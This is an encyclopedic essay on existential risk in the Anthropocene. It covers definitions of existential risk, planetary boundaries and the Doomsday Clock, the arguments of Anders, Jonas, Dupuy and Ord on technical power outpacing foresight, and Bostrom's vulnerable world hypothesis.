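# Existential Risk from Technology in the Anthropocene: How Technical Power and Politics Combine

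## What "existential risk" and "Anthropocene" mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Anthropocene is the period in which human activity is a main force shaping the Earth's climate, chemistry and living systems. The first term comes from philosophy and the second from Earth science. Both came into wide use after 2000, but the change they describe began earlier: since 1945, people have been able to damage the whole planet, whether quickly, as with nuclear weapons, or slowly, as with the gases that warm the climate. Writers on the subject disagree about how much of the danger comes from the technologies and how much from the politics around them.

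### Extinction and lost potential

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk research, dates the field's beginning to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Earlier writers had worried about extinction and the fall of civilisation. Bostrom's second clause added outcomes in which people survive, such as a society that collapses and never rebuilds, or one that permanently stops progressing. In 2013 he restated the definition to specify *premature* extinction and the potential for *desirable* development. This excludes cases where a species dies out after a very long and full history, or loses only the chance of a bad future.

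Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any risk of serious harm to human well-being on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a global catastrophe, but if societies rebuilt afterwards it would not be an existential one. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because nobody living through a collapse can know whether recovery will follow.

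Most of the argument has been about the word "potential". Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four types by their outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop into posthumans, beings whom technology has carried far past present human limits. In a "shriek", posthumans arise but realise only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation drifts away from nearly everything of value. The crunch is a strange category because, taken literally, it means that a peaceful humanity that lived well for a million years without re-engineering itself would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond their biology, may accept that, but most other people would not.

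Bostrom also drew on total utilitarianism, which judges acts by the sum of well-being they produce and therefore counts the happy lives that extinction would prevent. In 2003 he estimated that computers built from the planets of our local supercluster of galaxies could run about 10<sup>38</sup> simulated lives per century. The philosopher Jan Narveson had already rejected that way of counting, writing that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". Beard and Torres think most people who meet the subject in these terms will find it absurd, but add that its unpopularity does not make it false.

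Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord objected to Bostrom's requirement of permanence. In 2015 they proposed that an existential catastrophe is an event "which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the sum of each possible future's worth multiplied by its probability. Suppose a good future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and humanity has an even chance of the good one. The expected value is 50. If a worldwide tyranny then takes power, and the chance of ever escaping it and reaching the good future is one in ten, expected value drops to 10, a loss of four-fifths on the day the tyranny begins. Even if the regime falls two centuries later, its rise was an existential catastrophe by their definition, though not by Bostrom's, since nothing permanent took place. The drawback of their definition is that two people with different probabilities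 or values can disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened.

A smaller group of researchers worries about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilisation could realise all its technical potential and still contain so much suffering that an empty planet would be better.

A definition that includes lost potential is less simple than one limited to extinction, but it covers the outcomes in which politics matters most. Examples are a ruined society that cannot rebuild and a lock-in, meaning a political or technical order that the people living under it can no longer change. Caring about these outcomes doesn't require believing in posthumans or counting trillions of unborn people, because people who can never again correct their mistakes have lost something large on almost any view of a good future.

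### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Suppose a drought destroys the grain harvest in two neighbouring countries. The first has full granaries, money to import food and a government that can distribute it, so its people pay more for bread. The second sold its reserves the year before, and a civil war has closed its roads, so its people starve. The drought is the *hazard*, the event or process that could do the harm. The empty granaries and closed roads are *vulnerabilities*, weaknesses that let the hazard do great harm. *Exposure* means the people and systems the hazard can reach, here everyone who depends on that harvest. A third country that grows its own rice and buys no grain from the region has little exposure, even if its government works badly.

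The same vocabulary applies to much larger disasters, where a list of hazards alone would leave out who is exposed and what their survival depends on. In a nuclear war the weapons are the most obvious hazard, but burning cities could also send soot into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Exposure would include countries that had no part in the war, and their survival would depend heavily on how much food they had stored and whether they could share it.

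For a long time the field mostly made such lists. Beard and Torres describe an "etiological" method, in which a researcher starts from a single cause, traces the steps to disaster and looks for one to interrupt. The method works well when there are few routes from cause to catastrophe. They also point out that scientists who warned about their own discoveries often opposed measures to reduce vulnerability, such as civil defence, because they doubted the measures would work and feared that the promise of protection would weaken the case for removing the hazard. That worry was reasonable in the Cold War, but it meant that vulnerability, which is half of the problem, received little study.

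### The Anthropocene, with and without an epoch

In a two-page newsletter article, *The Anthropocene*, Crutzen and Stoermer (2000) proposed "Anthropocene" as the name for the current geological epoch. The epoch is officially called the Holocene and began about 11,700 years ago, as the last ice age ended. They supported the proposal mostly with a list of quantities. The human population had grown tenfold in three centuries. People had transformed 30 to 50 percent of the land surface and were using more than half of all accessible fresh water. Factories fixed more nitrogen for fertiliser than all natural ecosystems on land did, and carbon dioxide in the air had risen by more than 30 percent. They suggested the late eighteenth century as a starting point, because ice cores show greenhouse gases starting to rise then and James Watt was improving the steam engine, but called any exact date "somewhat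 arbitrary".

The article also touches on existential risk, though it does not use the term. Crutzen and Stoermer wrote that humanity would remain a geological force for many millennia unless a major catastrophe intervened. Their examples included a huge volcanic eruption, an epidemic, a large nuclear war, an asteroid impact and the continued plundering of the Earth's resources. They thought a well-informed and well-organised humanity could prevent the last three.

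A long dispute centred on the starting date. A geological epoch needs a boundary that geologists can find in layers of rock or sediment around the world. A working group began gathering evidence in 2009 and later settled on 1952, with plutonium from nuclear weapons tests as a main marker. Its members wanted a sharp signal that coincided with the steep mid-century rise in population, energy use and industry, though they did not think human influence began that year.

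In 2024 the responsible subcommission voted the proposal down by 12 to 4, with two abstentions, according to Blizovsky's Hebrew-language account, *הקרב על האנתרופוקן מתחדש* (2026). Several opponents, among them Philip Gibbard of Cambridge, prefer to call the Anthropocene a geological *event*. Such an event can last very long and begin at different times in different places, like the Great Oxidation Event that brought oxygen into the early atmosphere. According to AGU's *Commentaries and the importance of the Anthropocene* (2025), the term is attractive because it would let researchers set the time frame aside and study the human actions themselves.

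The losing side also attacked the procedure. According to Mapping Ignorance's *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures* (2026), members of the working group said that the voters had too little time and that many had stayed past the end of their terms, and the historian Naomi Oreskes called the vote "a sham". In October 2026 Jürgen Renn and three co-authors demanded the release of unpublished documents and an independent review. People involved in the decision reply that they followed the rules. The decision stands, so the present is still officially part of the Holocene.

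The vote was not about whether humans have changed the planet. When IUGS (2024), the international union of geologists, approved the rejection, it called the term "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system" and expected scientists, politicians and the public to go on using it. They have, but in different senses. *The meaning of the Anthropocene* (2024), a comment in *Nature*, identifies four main uses among different groups. Some political theorists dislike the name because it implies that all of humanity did what only a part of it did.

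### Planetary boundaries

The term "Anthropocene" describes a condition but not how severe it is. To assess severity, Earth scientists often use the planetary boundaries, which are limits on nine processes that keep the planet stable and able to support life. In its diagram of the boundaries, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) uses green for the safe zone, yellow for increasing risk and red for danger.

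Human activity has now crossed seven of the nine, according to PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports how far each has gone:

| Zone in 2026 | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; biosphere integrity (the health and variety of living systems); biogeochemical flows (chiefly nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser); novel entities (such as synthetic chemicals and plastics) |
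| Increasing risk | Land-system change; freshwater change; ocean acidification |
| Within the boundary | Ozone depletion in the stratosphere; atmospheric aerosols (fine particles in the air) |

Six of the nine planetary boundaries had been broken in 2024, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. All seven are at their worst recorded levels. The other two have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), which draws on the institute's report, although the global figure for aerosols can hide unsafe air in particular regions.

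The seven crossed boundaries are not seven catastrophes, because a breach does not bring drastic change overnight, as IEMA's *six out of nine planetary boundaries breached scientists warn* explained when the count was six. The boundaries describe the state of the Earth and don't directly measure what happens to people, which is the concern of existential risk. In 2014 the risk scholar Seth Baum and the Earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh tried to connect the two by asking how far a global system can change before human resilience, the ability to adapt, is likely to fail and leave an irreversible loss. Beard and Torres consider this framework important but underdeveloped, so the number of crossed boundaries cannot yet be turned into a probability of collapse.

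### From the bomb to a field of study

The idea that humanity might simply die out, with no afterlife or rebirth to follow, is fairly recent. Most naturalists denied that any species could go extinct until Georges Cuvier showed that certain bones from Siberia and North America belonged to vanished animals. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only way scientists agreed everyone might die was the slow running down of the universe. The atomic bomb added another, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Ecologists identified a different danger of similar size. In *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson named environmental contamination alongside nuclear war as the central problem of the age, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* used computer models to argue that existing trends would reach their limits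 within a century. The two concerns met in the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", the cold and famine that soot from burning cities could cause.

Concern then spread to emerging technologies. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that some kinds of research were too dangerous to pursue, and soon afterwards the astronomer Martin Rees surveyed the threats from biotechnology, AI and other sources, giving civilisation about even odds of surviving the century. Bostrom's 2002 paper put all such dangers into one category, which made it possible to study them together. After 2009 the effective altruism movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good, brought money and people into the field and steered much of its effort towards AI and engineered pandemics. Ord, one of the movement's founders, later argued that humanity's power has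 outgrown its wisdom. More recently, researchers from disaster studies, Earth science and public policy have turned attention back to vulnerability and exposure.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known public image of existential risk, is older than the field that studies it. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the magazine introduced the clock in 1947. Midnight stands for global destruction, and the first setting was seven minutes to midnight. The *Bulletin* moved the clock to two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and back to seventeen in 1991, at the end of the Cold War.

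In January 2026 the magazine's Science and Security Board, a panel of experts, set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest setting so far. The board's reasons, given in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), involve both technology and politics. It cited growing and modernising nuclear arsenals, record carbon dioxide levels, the military use of AI, and "mirror life", synthetic microbes built from mirror-image molecules that might escape the natural checks on their growth. It also cited three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, and the spread of nationalistic autocracy. The board did not regard such autocracy as an existential threat in itself, but said it makes the other threats harder to reverse.

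The clock's setting is the considered judgement of a well-informed panel that wants governments to act. The panel uses no formula, and 85 seconds does not correspond to any probability. Settings from different decades are also hard to compare, because the early ones were about nuclear weapons and the present one also covers climate, biology and AI.

In 1991 the hands of the Doomsday Clock moved a long way back because relations between the nuclear-armed states had changed, even though thousands of warheads and the knowledge to build more remained. Yet states had been bitter rivals long before 1945, and none could have ended civilisation, because the means did not exist. This history raises the question of whether the danger lies in the tools, in the way societies arrange power over them, or in how the two affect each other.

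## The view that technical power has outgrown foresight

The oldest account of the danger since 1945 holds that people can build things whose effects they cannot foresee, imagine or answer for, and that a better government would still consist of people with the same limits. The German philosopher Günther Anders developed this idea in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb in mind. Hans Jonas built an ethics on it in the 1970s, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy used it to develop a new way of thinking about the future, and Toby Ord presented its best-known current version in *The Precipice* (2020). The modern field largely overlooked its predecessors. *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) argues that the field's researchers believed they were almost alone with their concerns because they had so little contact with history and political theory.

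### Anders and the hydrogen bomb

In his 1956 essay *Reflections on the H Bomb*, Anders divided history into three periods, each with its own proposition about death. For most of history, the proposition was that all men are mortal. After the Nazi extermination camps, it became that all men are exterminable, and with the bomb, that mankind as a whole is exterminable. He thought the last step meant more than a larger number of deaths. People had always died inside a human world that would outlast them and might remember them, but if everyone died, nobody would be left for whom anything had ever happened.

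To explain how ordinary people could bring this about, Anders began with a single murder. A murderer can picture the victim, feel horror and repent, so imagination and feeling roughly match the deed. But nobody can picture a city full of corpses or mourn a million people. Since horror at the result is much of what holds people back, they can be less reluctant to commit a huge crime than a small one. Anders (1957), in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, stated this as a rule: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." In his main book, which appeared in German in 1956 and in English only in 2025, he called the mismatch the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists its forms: gaps between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the machine and the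 human body.

Another of Anders's arguments concerns the organisation of work more than psychology. Thousands of people contribute to a bomb. Each does a small job conscientiously, none sees the whole, and the last person in the chain only sets off what the others prepared. Nobody is the agent in the usual sense, so everyone can have a good conscience. Anders added that people were handing the remaining judgement to computers, which calculate profits against losses and therefore count the end of the world as one more finite loss.

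Anders wanted people to exercise their imagination deliberately until they could feel what they were able to do. He admitted that this capacity might be fixed, but thought a moralist had to demand the attempt anyway. Above all he wanted more fear, a demand he shortened to "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself" (quoted in The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene*, 2024). He thought his contemporaries, who liked to say they lived in an age of fear, had lost the ability to be afraid, partly because the division of labour let everyone leave the bomb to politicians and generals. In *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, the Spanish version of a discussion paper his students requested after a two-day seminar in Berlin in 1959, Anders (1960) called for a fear that people would feel on behalf of later generations and that would drive them into the streets and not into shelters.

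Even if governments stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and dismantled every warhead, people would still know how to make new ones. Anders therefore concluded that no treaty could end the danger permanently, and that humanity would have to keep refusing to use the weapons every day for as long as it existed.

### Jonas's new duty

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, extended the argument from the bomb to modern technology in general. He began with inherited ethics. In the Greece of Sophocles, a farmer could plough every year and the earth recovered, and no fisherman could empty the sea, so the treatment of nature raised no moral questions. Ethics concerned dealings between people alive at the same time. People saw the results of their actions quickly, and a decent person needed no science to act well.

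Modern technology has removed each of these conditions. Its effects reach the whole planet, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a new situation created by earlier actions. Knowing what one's actions will cause therefore becomes a duty. Nobody can fully meet it, because predictive knowledge lags behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power, and past experience is a poor guide to unprecedented conditions. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

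Jonas then proposed a new imperative, which he worded in several ways. One version says that people should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The simplest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He modelled it on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tests whether a person could will the principle of an action as a law for everyone without contradiction. Jonas pointed out that Kant's test can't protect the future, since there is no contradiction in willing a happy present and no humanity afterwards. His own imperative concerns the real effects of actions, and he addressed it to public policy because private conduct rarely operates on that scale.

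Jonas still had to explain why there must be people at all. "And here is where I get stuck," he wrote in 1972, because he thought modern science had stripped nature of value and so removed the ground for any such duty. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he tried to supply that ground, arguing that living things have purposes, beginning with staying alive, and that a world with purposes is better than one without them. Humans are the only beings who can take responsibility for other living things, so their first duty is to keep such beings in existence. In *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Dinneen (2014) notes that Jonas conceded in an endnote that his starting point "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". A reader who lacks that preference has little reason to accept the argument. The duty itself has stronger support than this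 argument gives it, since ending humanity for the sake of present comfort would be wrong under most moral theories.

### The heuristics of fear

In 1972 Jonas thought fear worked only against dangers near enough to harm the people causing them, and he wondered whether anything short of the sacred could restrain people for the sake of the distant future. By 1979 he had given fear a larger role in his "heuristics of fear", a method of discovery based on the idea that people often recognise what they value only when they see it under threat. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *Heurystyka strachu*, takes this to be why fear can guide responsibility despite its ambivalence. One of Jonas's examples was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A reader who recoils from its drugged and contented citizens learns something about human dignity that a definition might not convey.

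Jonas therefore asked people to imagine the distant harms that their technology could cause, and to let the picture move them without panicking. He thought the ordinary fear of death would largely suffice to prevent a nuclear war. He worried about the slow disaster, caused by rising production, consumption and population, that later generations will suffer. A duty to be afraid sounds odd, because nobody can produce a feeling at will. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, answers that people are being asked to imagine, which they can do and which may then change what they feel. The same answer would help Anders, whose exercises aim at feelings that may lie beyond human reach.

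Jonas paired the method with a practical rule, to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He defended it on the grounds that the stakes are enormous and predictions are unreliable. The rule rests on an axiom that no one may ever wager the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. This axiom limits the rule to cases where everything is at stake, so a town would not have to refuse a railway because someone has a bad feeling about it. Whether anyone can turn such a rule into a workable method of decision, and at what cost, is a separate problem about spending to prevent unlikely disasters.

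### Dupuy and the prophet's dilemma

Jonas hoped that a vivid picture of a possible disaster would move people, but Dupuy thinks the problem is that the disaster seems only possible. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he argues that people do so little about climate change because they don't believe what they know, not because they are uncertain. They already know, he says, that great disruption will follow if China, India and Brazil keep following the model of development that richer countries gave them. He compares them with the many European Jews who refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform, and recalls that Primo Levi explained this refusal with an old German saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist.

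Dupuy blames the common picture of the future as a tree whose branches are all still open. As long as the disaster sits on one branch, people count on reaching another. He proposes "projected time", in which people treat the future as fixed and the catastrophe as part of it. They place themselves after the event, look back, and ask what could have prevented it. The Doomsday Clock works similarly, since its makers keep publishing an image of the approaching end in the hope that it never comes.

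A prophet whose warning prevents a disaster can appear to have been wrong. In the Bible, Jonah knows that if he announces the destruction of Nineveh, its people may repent and God may spare them, which would make him a false prophet. In a passage that Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* quotes, Dupuy names the problem after both Jonah and Jonas. Jonas was not troubled by it. He said of alarmists whose disasters fail to arrive that "to have been wrong may be their merit." His prophecy was a warning about what would happen if people carried on as before, so it stays true when they change course. Dupuy finds this inadequate because people already ignore warnings.

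Taken literally, his proposal is incoherent, because people who believe that a flood will drown their town whatever they do have no reason to build a dyke. A coherent public forecast would have to match the risk that remains after people respond to it. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 80 percent if the official forecast is zero, and falls in a straight line to 10 percent as the forecast rises to 100 percent. If *q* is the forecast, the real risk is 0.8 − 0.7*q*. A forecast of certainty is then badly wrong, since people respond and the risk drops to 10 percent. A forecast of 10 percent is also wrong, because few people act and the risk is still 73 percent. Only a forecast of about 47 percent matches the risk that results from it.

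An accurate self-fulfilling forecast exists in this example, but it isn't a certainty, and it leaves people in more danger than the false prophecy of doom would. That gives a well-meaning expert a motive to exaggerate, though the motive weakens if people remember the last exaggeration and discount the next one.

Dupuy's reply rests on a distinction between uncertainty, which is a limit on what observers know, and indeterminacy, which belongs to the world itself. He introduces it in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* with Werner Heisenberg's principle in quantum physics, whose German name can mean either. In Dupuy's fixed future the catastrophe and its avoidance are both present, with a small weight on the catastrophe, so people steer away from it but can never dismiss it. His model is nuclear deterrence, in which the threat restrains both sides because it could always be carried out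 by accident. Even an averted disaster keeps a kind of reality for Dupuy, whom Simmons (2016) quotes in *Reasoning the Disaster* as saying that "it will forever remain true that it could have taken place".

This keeps the theory consistent but gives up the certainty that was supposed to motivate people to act. The valuable part of Dupuy's theory is the exercise of imagining that the catastrophe has happened and looking back on it, which doesn't require a new metaphysics of time. Psychologists would have to test whether the exercise moves people more than a plain warning does, and certainty of doom could just as well make them give up.

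### Ord's precipice

Ord calls the present period of danger the Precipice and dates its start to 16 July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb. He argues that humanity had become powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom, including foresight, patience and self-restraint, had grown only haltingly. He compares humanity to an adolescent with new physical strength and little self-control. He thinks the Precipice has to be short, because humanity will either reduce the risk or eventually suffer an existential catastrophe. He estimates the risk at one in six for the current century. If it stayed at that level, the chance of getting through ten centuries without such a catastrophe would be (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 16 percent.

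His strategy has three stages. The first is existential security, in which the risk is low and stays low, so people must build lasting protections as well as deal with current hazards. In the second, the Long Reflection, humanity would slowly work out which futures are worth having and avoid irreversible steps until it had a better idea. In the third, it would set out to achieve its potential, perhaps over billions of years and far beyond the Earth. This order lets people cooperate on safety without first agreeing about the good life. A delay of a few centuries matters little when so much time lies ahead.

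Ord shares Jonas's diagnosis but wants to protect something different. Jonas wanted there to be human beings capable of responsibility, and held that humanity ought to continue "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness". For Ord, much of what makes extinction terrible is the size and quality of the future it would destroy, although he also appeals to what people owe their ancestors and to the possibility that humans are the only intelligent life in the universe. A modest human population that lived on Earth until the sun made the planet uninhabitable would satisfy Jonas's imperative, but by Ord's standard it might have lost most of its potential.

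Jonas and Ord also disagree about gambles. Imagine a technology with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 99 percent chance of making the future ten times as valuable. A simple expected-value calculation favors the gamble, since 0.99 × 10 is 9.9 times the value of the future without it. Jonas's axiom rules it out at any odds. Ord would probably refuse too, but because waiting for a safer version loses so little, and that reason would no longer apply if waiting meant losing a lot.

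Jonas's axiom covers the essence of humanity as well as its existence, which rules out some conclusions that humanity might reach during Ord's Long Reflection. In 1972 Jonas considered the prospect of extending life indefinitely. He argued that a world without death could have almost no births, and would lose the newcomers who see everything for the first time. He said he was only raising a question. But a humanity that redesigned itself beyond recognition would fail his test of "genuine human life", even if its successors lived long and happy lives.

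### Whether humanity can be wise or foolish

Talk of humanity's wisdom wrongly suggests a single person who could have known better. Anders mentions Japanese fishermen who were contaminated by fallout from a hydrogen bomb test. They had no part in inventing the bomb, so the failure to imagine its consequences was not theirs. Dawsey objects that blaming a universal failure of the human mind hides class conflict and the part that competition for profit plays in deciding which machines get built. *Calamity Theory*, a critique of existential risk studies, similarly argues that danger falls more heavily on some people than on others, so reducing it makes sense only in concrete situations such as colonialism, racism and economic oppression.

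Anders had already dismissed part of this. He thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, because the bomb would kill both classes. Both are exposed to the bomb, but that doesn't mean they are equally responsible for it. Anders also cared about power. According to van Munster and Sylvest, he was trying to update Marxist thought for an age of technology.

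Ord replies that the single agent is an idealisation, used to ask what humanity would do if it could act coherently and then to work out what particular governments, companies and people should do to get closer to that. Jonas said that the actor he meant was collective and that his imperative was for public policy. Both replies are fair. A road system can be dangerous even if every driver is careful, and a world can be called "unwise" if its institutions fail to notice and correct their mistakes.

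The defence works, but it changes the diagnosis, because if wisdom belongs to institutions, a shortage of foresight is only one of the ways they can fail. In 1949 a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and two members warned that its destructiveness had no limit. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead the following January, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, although his advisers had seen the danger clearly. Anders's own account of the division of labour also supports this broader diagnosis, since it explains how people who are individually neither stupid nor cruel can produce a monstrous result.

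### When there is something to fear on both sides

Truman's decision also shows how fear can add to the danger. American leaders feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb more than their own. Fears also conflict over nuclear power, where one person imagines a meltdown and another imagines the warming from burning coal instead. A rule that favours the bad forecast doesn't help people choose when both forecasts are bad.

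Jonas's axiom settles some of these cases, because it gives priority only to fears for humanity as a whole. A country's fear of losing a war ranks below the fear of a war that would end mankind. Anders reached the same result by arguing that the bomb cannot be a means to victory or freedom, because its use would destroy whatever ends it was supposed to serve. This argument is persuasive against fighting an all-out nuclear war but weaker against building a deterrent, whose defenders say that they are also trying to prevent that war. Anders replied that no one makes a thing solely to not use it, and that the United States had already dropped two atomic bombs.

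Jonas also admitted that his approach was one-sided. He borrowed Aristotle's advice that people should lean away from the fault to which they are more prone, and he thought the modern fault was excessive hope in technology. The advice is sensible, but it depends on judging correctly which fault is more likely, and a society can be reckless with one technology and timid with another. Ferguson offers some help by separating three questions people can ask about fear: whether it fits its object, whether it leads to useful action, and what it reveals about a person's character. On that reading, fear is a reason to begin an inquiry but does not settle its outcome.

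Jonas's rule still cannot settle some cases. If only a nuclear explosive could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, keeping such devices and abolishing them would both put humanity at risk. Choosing between them would require estimating which risk was larger, but Jonas designed his rule for situations where nobody can make such estimates reliably.

### The political order each author had in mind

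Anders refused to recognise any "clerics of the Apocalypse" with special authority over the bomb. He argued that politicians and generals held their positions through the division of labour and were as incapable of imagining the end of the world as anyone else, so every person had the same right and duty to speak up. He also urged people to break up discussions that treated nuclear weapons purely as a matter of tactics, even if others mocked them as politically immature. This politics of protest leaves open who would govern the technology after the protesters had won.

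Jonas had more doubts about democracy. He wrote in 1972 that representative government answers to present interests and that "the non-existent has no lobby." Those responsible will be dead by the time future people can complain. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he asked which political system could make people consume less, and thought a Marxism without its utopian dreams might do better than liberal capitalism because it could inspire sacrifice. He considered a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and even Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. He also examined the failings of actual communist states, but critics such as the political theorist Kerry Whiteside thought his argument could lead to ecological authoritarianism. Marianna Gensabella Furnari found it self-contradictory to impose by force a responsibility that ought to arise from freedom.

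Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as another exercise in fear. On this reading, Jonas describes the tyranny so that people will change their habits while they can still choose to. The book offers support for this, since Jonas wants the solution "freely if possible, compelled if necessary" and hopes that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few. But the reading doesn't make the tyranny any more plausible as a last resort, because Anders's point about shared incompetence applies to dictators too. If predictive knowledge lags behind technical power, a dictator can't be as well-informed as Jonas needs him to be, and citizens he has deceived are badly placed to correct him.

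The book's reception also counts against Jonas's pessimism, because elected politicians were at least willing to talk about people who could not vote for them. Ferguson describes the book's influence on the German Green Party, and Jonas recalled in his memoirs that members of all parties invoked his name in the Bundestag, the German parliament.

Dupuy does not propose a constitution, but Childs notes in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'* that Dupuy is indebted to Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial institutions, and wants to correct the counterproductive tendencies of present systems. Ord is closer to ordinary policy, favouring stronger international institutions and raising the possibility of a constitution for humanity. He leaves open how much central authority safety requires, and he recognises that a world government could make a bad political order permanent. He says much less about how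 governments that fear one another would agree to such arrangements.

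## The view that a divided world cannot control dangerous technology

A government can see a disaster coming and still help to cause it, if it expects its rivals to press ahead whatever it does. Truman faced this problem when deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Writers who consider such cases typical attribute the danger to the world's political division. Nearly two hundred governments answer to no common authority, and none of them can know what everyone in its own territory is doing. On this view, better foresight would help less than Anders or Jonas hoped, because nobody could act on it for humanity as a whole. Scholars of international relations have made similar arguments about states since the atomic bomb, and Nick Bostrom later extended the argument to individuals and small groups.

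### The urn and the hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, for harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn one yet, and he credits luck more than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

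Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. Nobody could have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world, so sooner or later people would have begun to destroy cities. The world avoided this because the materials a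 bomb needs are hard to make, which no one had planned.

Stated exactly, the vulnerable world hypothesis is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States lack the surveillance and policing to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
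- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are involved.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

In international relations, "anarchy" means only that no authority has power over states. Bostrom's condition also includes some anarchy within states, since even well-run ones fail to prevent every murder.

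Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no existential catastrophe ever happened. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in government, and the prospect of losing a billion people might justify them even if everyone else survived. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

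### Four kinds of black ball

In Bostrom's Type-1 scenario, "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. The easier the weapon is to make, the less damage each use has to do to devastate civilisation. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but civilisation probably would not if the same five could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual, which no punishment would deter, includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

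In the "safe first strike" scenario (Type-2a), even leaders with ordinary motives have a strong reason to attack. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, partly because submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track, and that one nuclear explosion could disable other warheads over a much wider area. Whichever side struck first would then have survived fairly well while the other was annihilated, and both would have known this in every crisis.

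In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), a great many people each do a little damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might have faced warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3, and drivers and factory owners would still have had the same reasons to burn fuel as they do now. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of annual income could tempt half the world's population into a practice, even if adoption by that many people would devastate civilisation.

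"Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) is an accident in which a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can contain hidden mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

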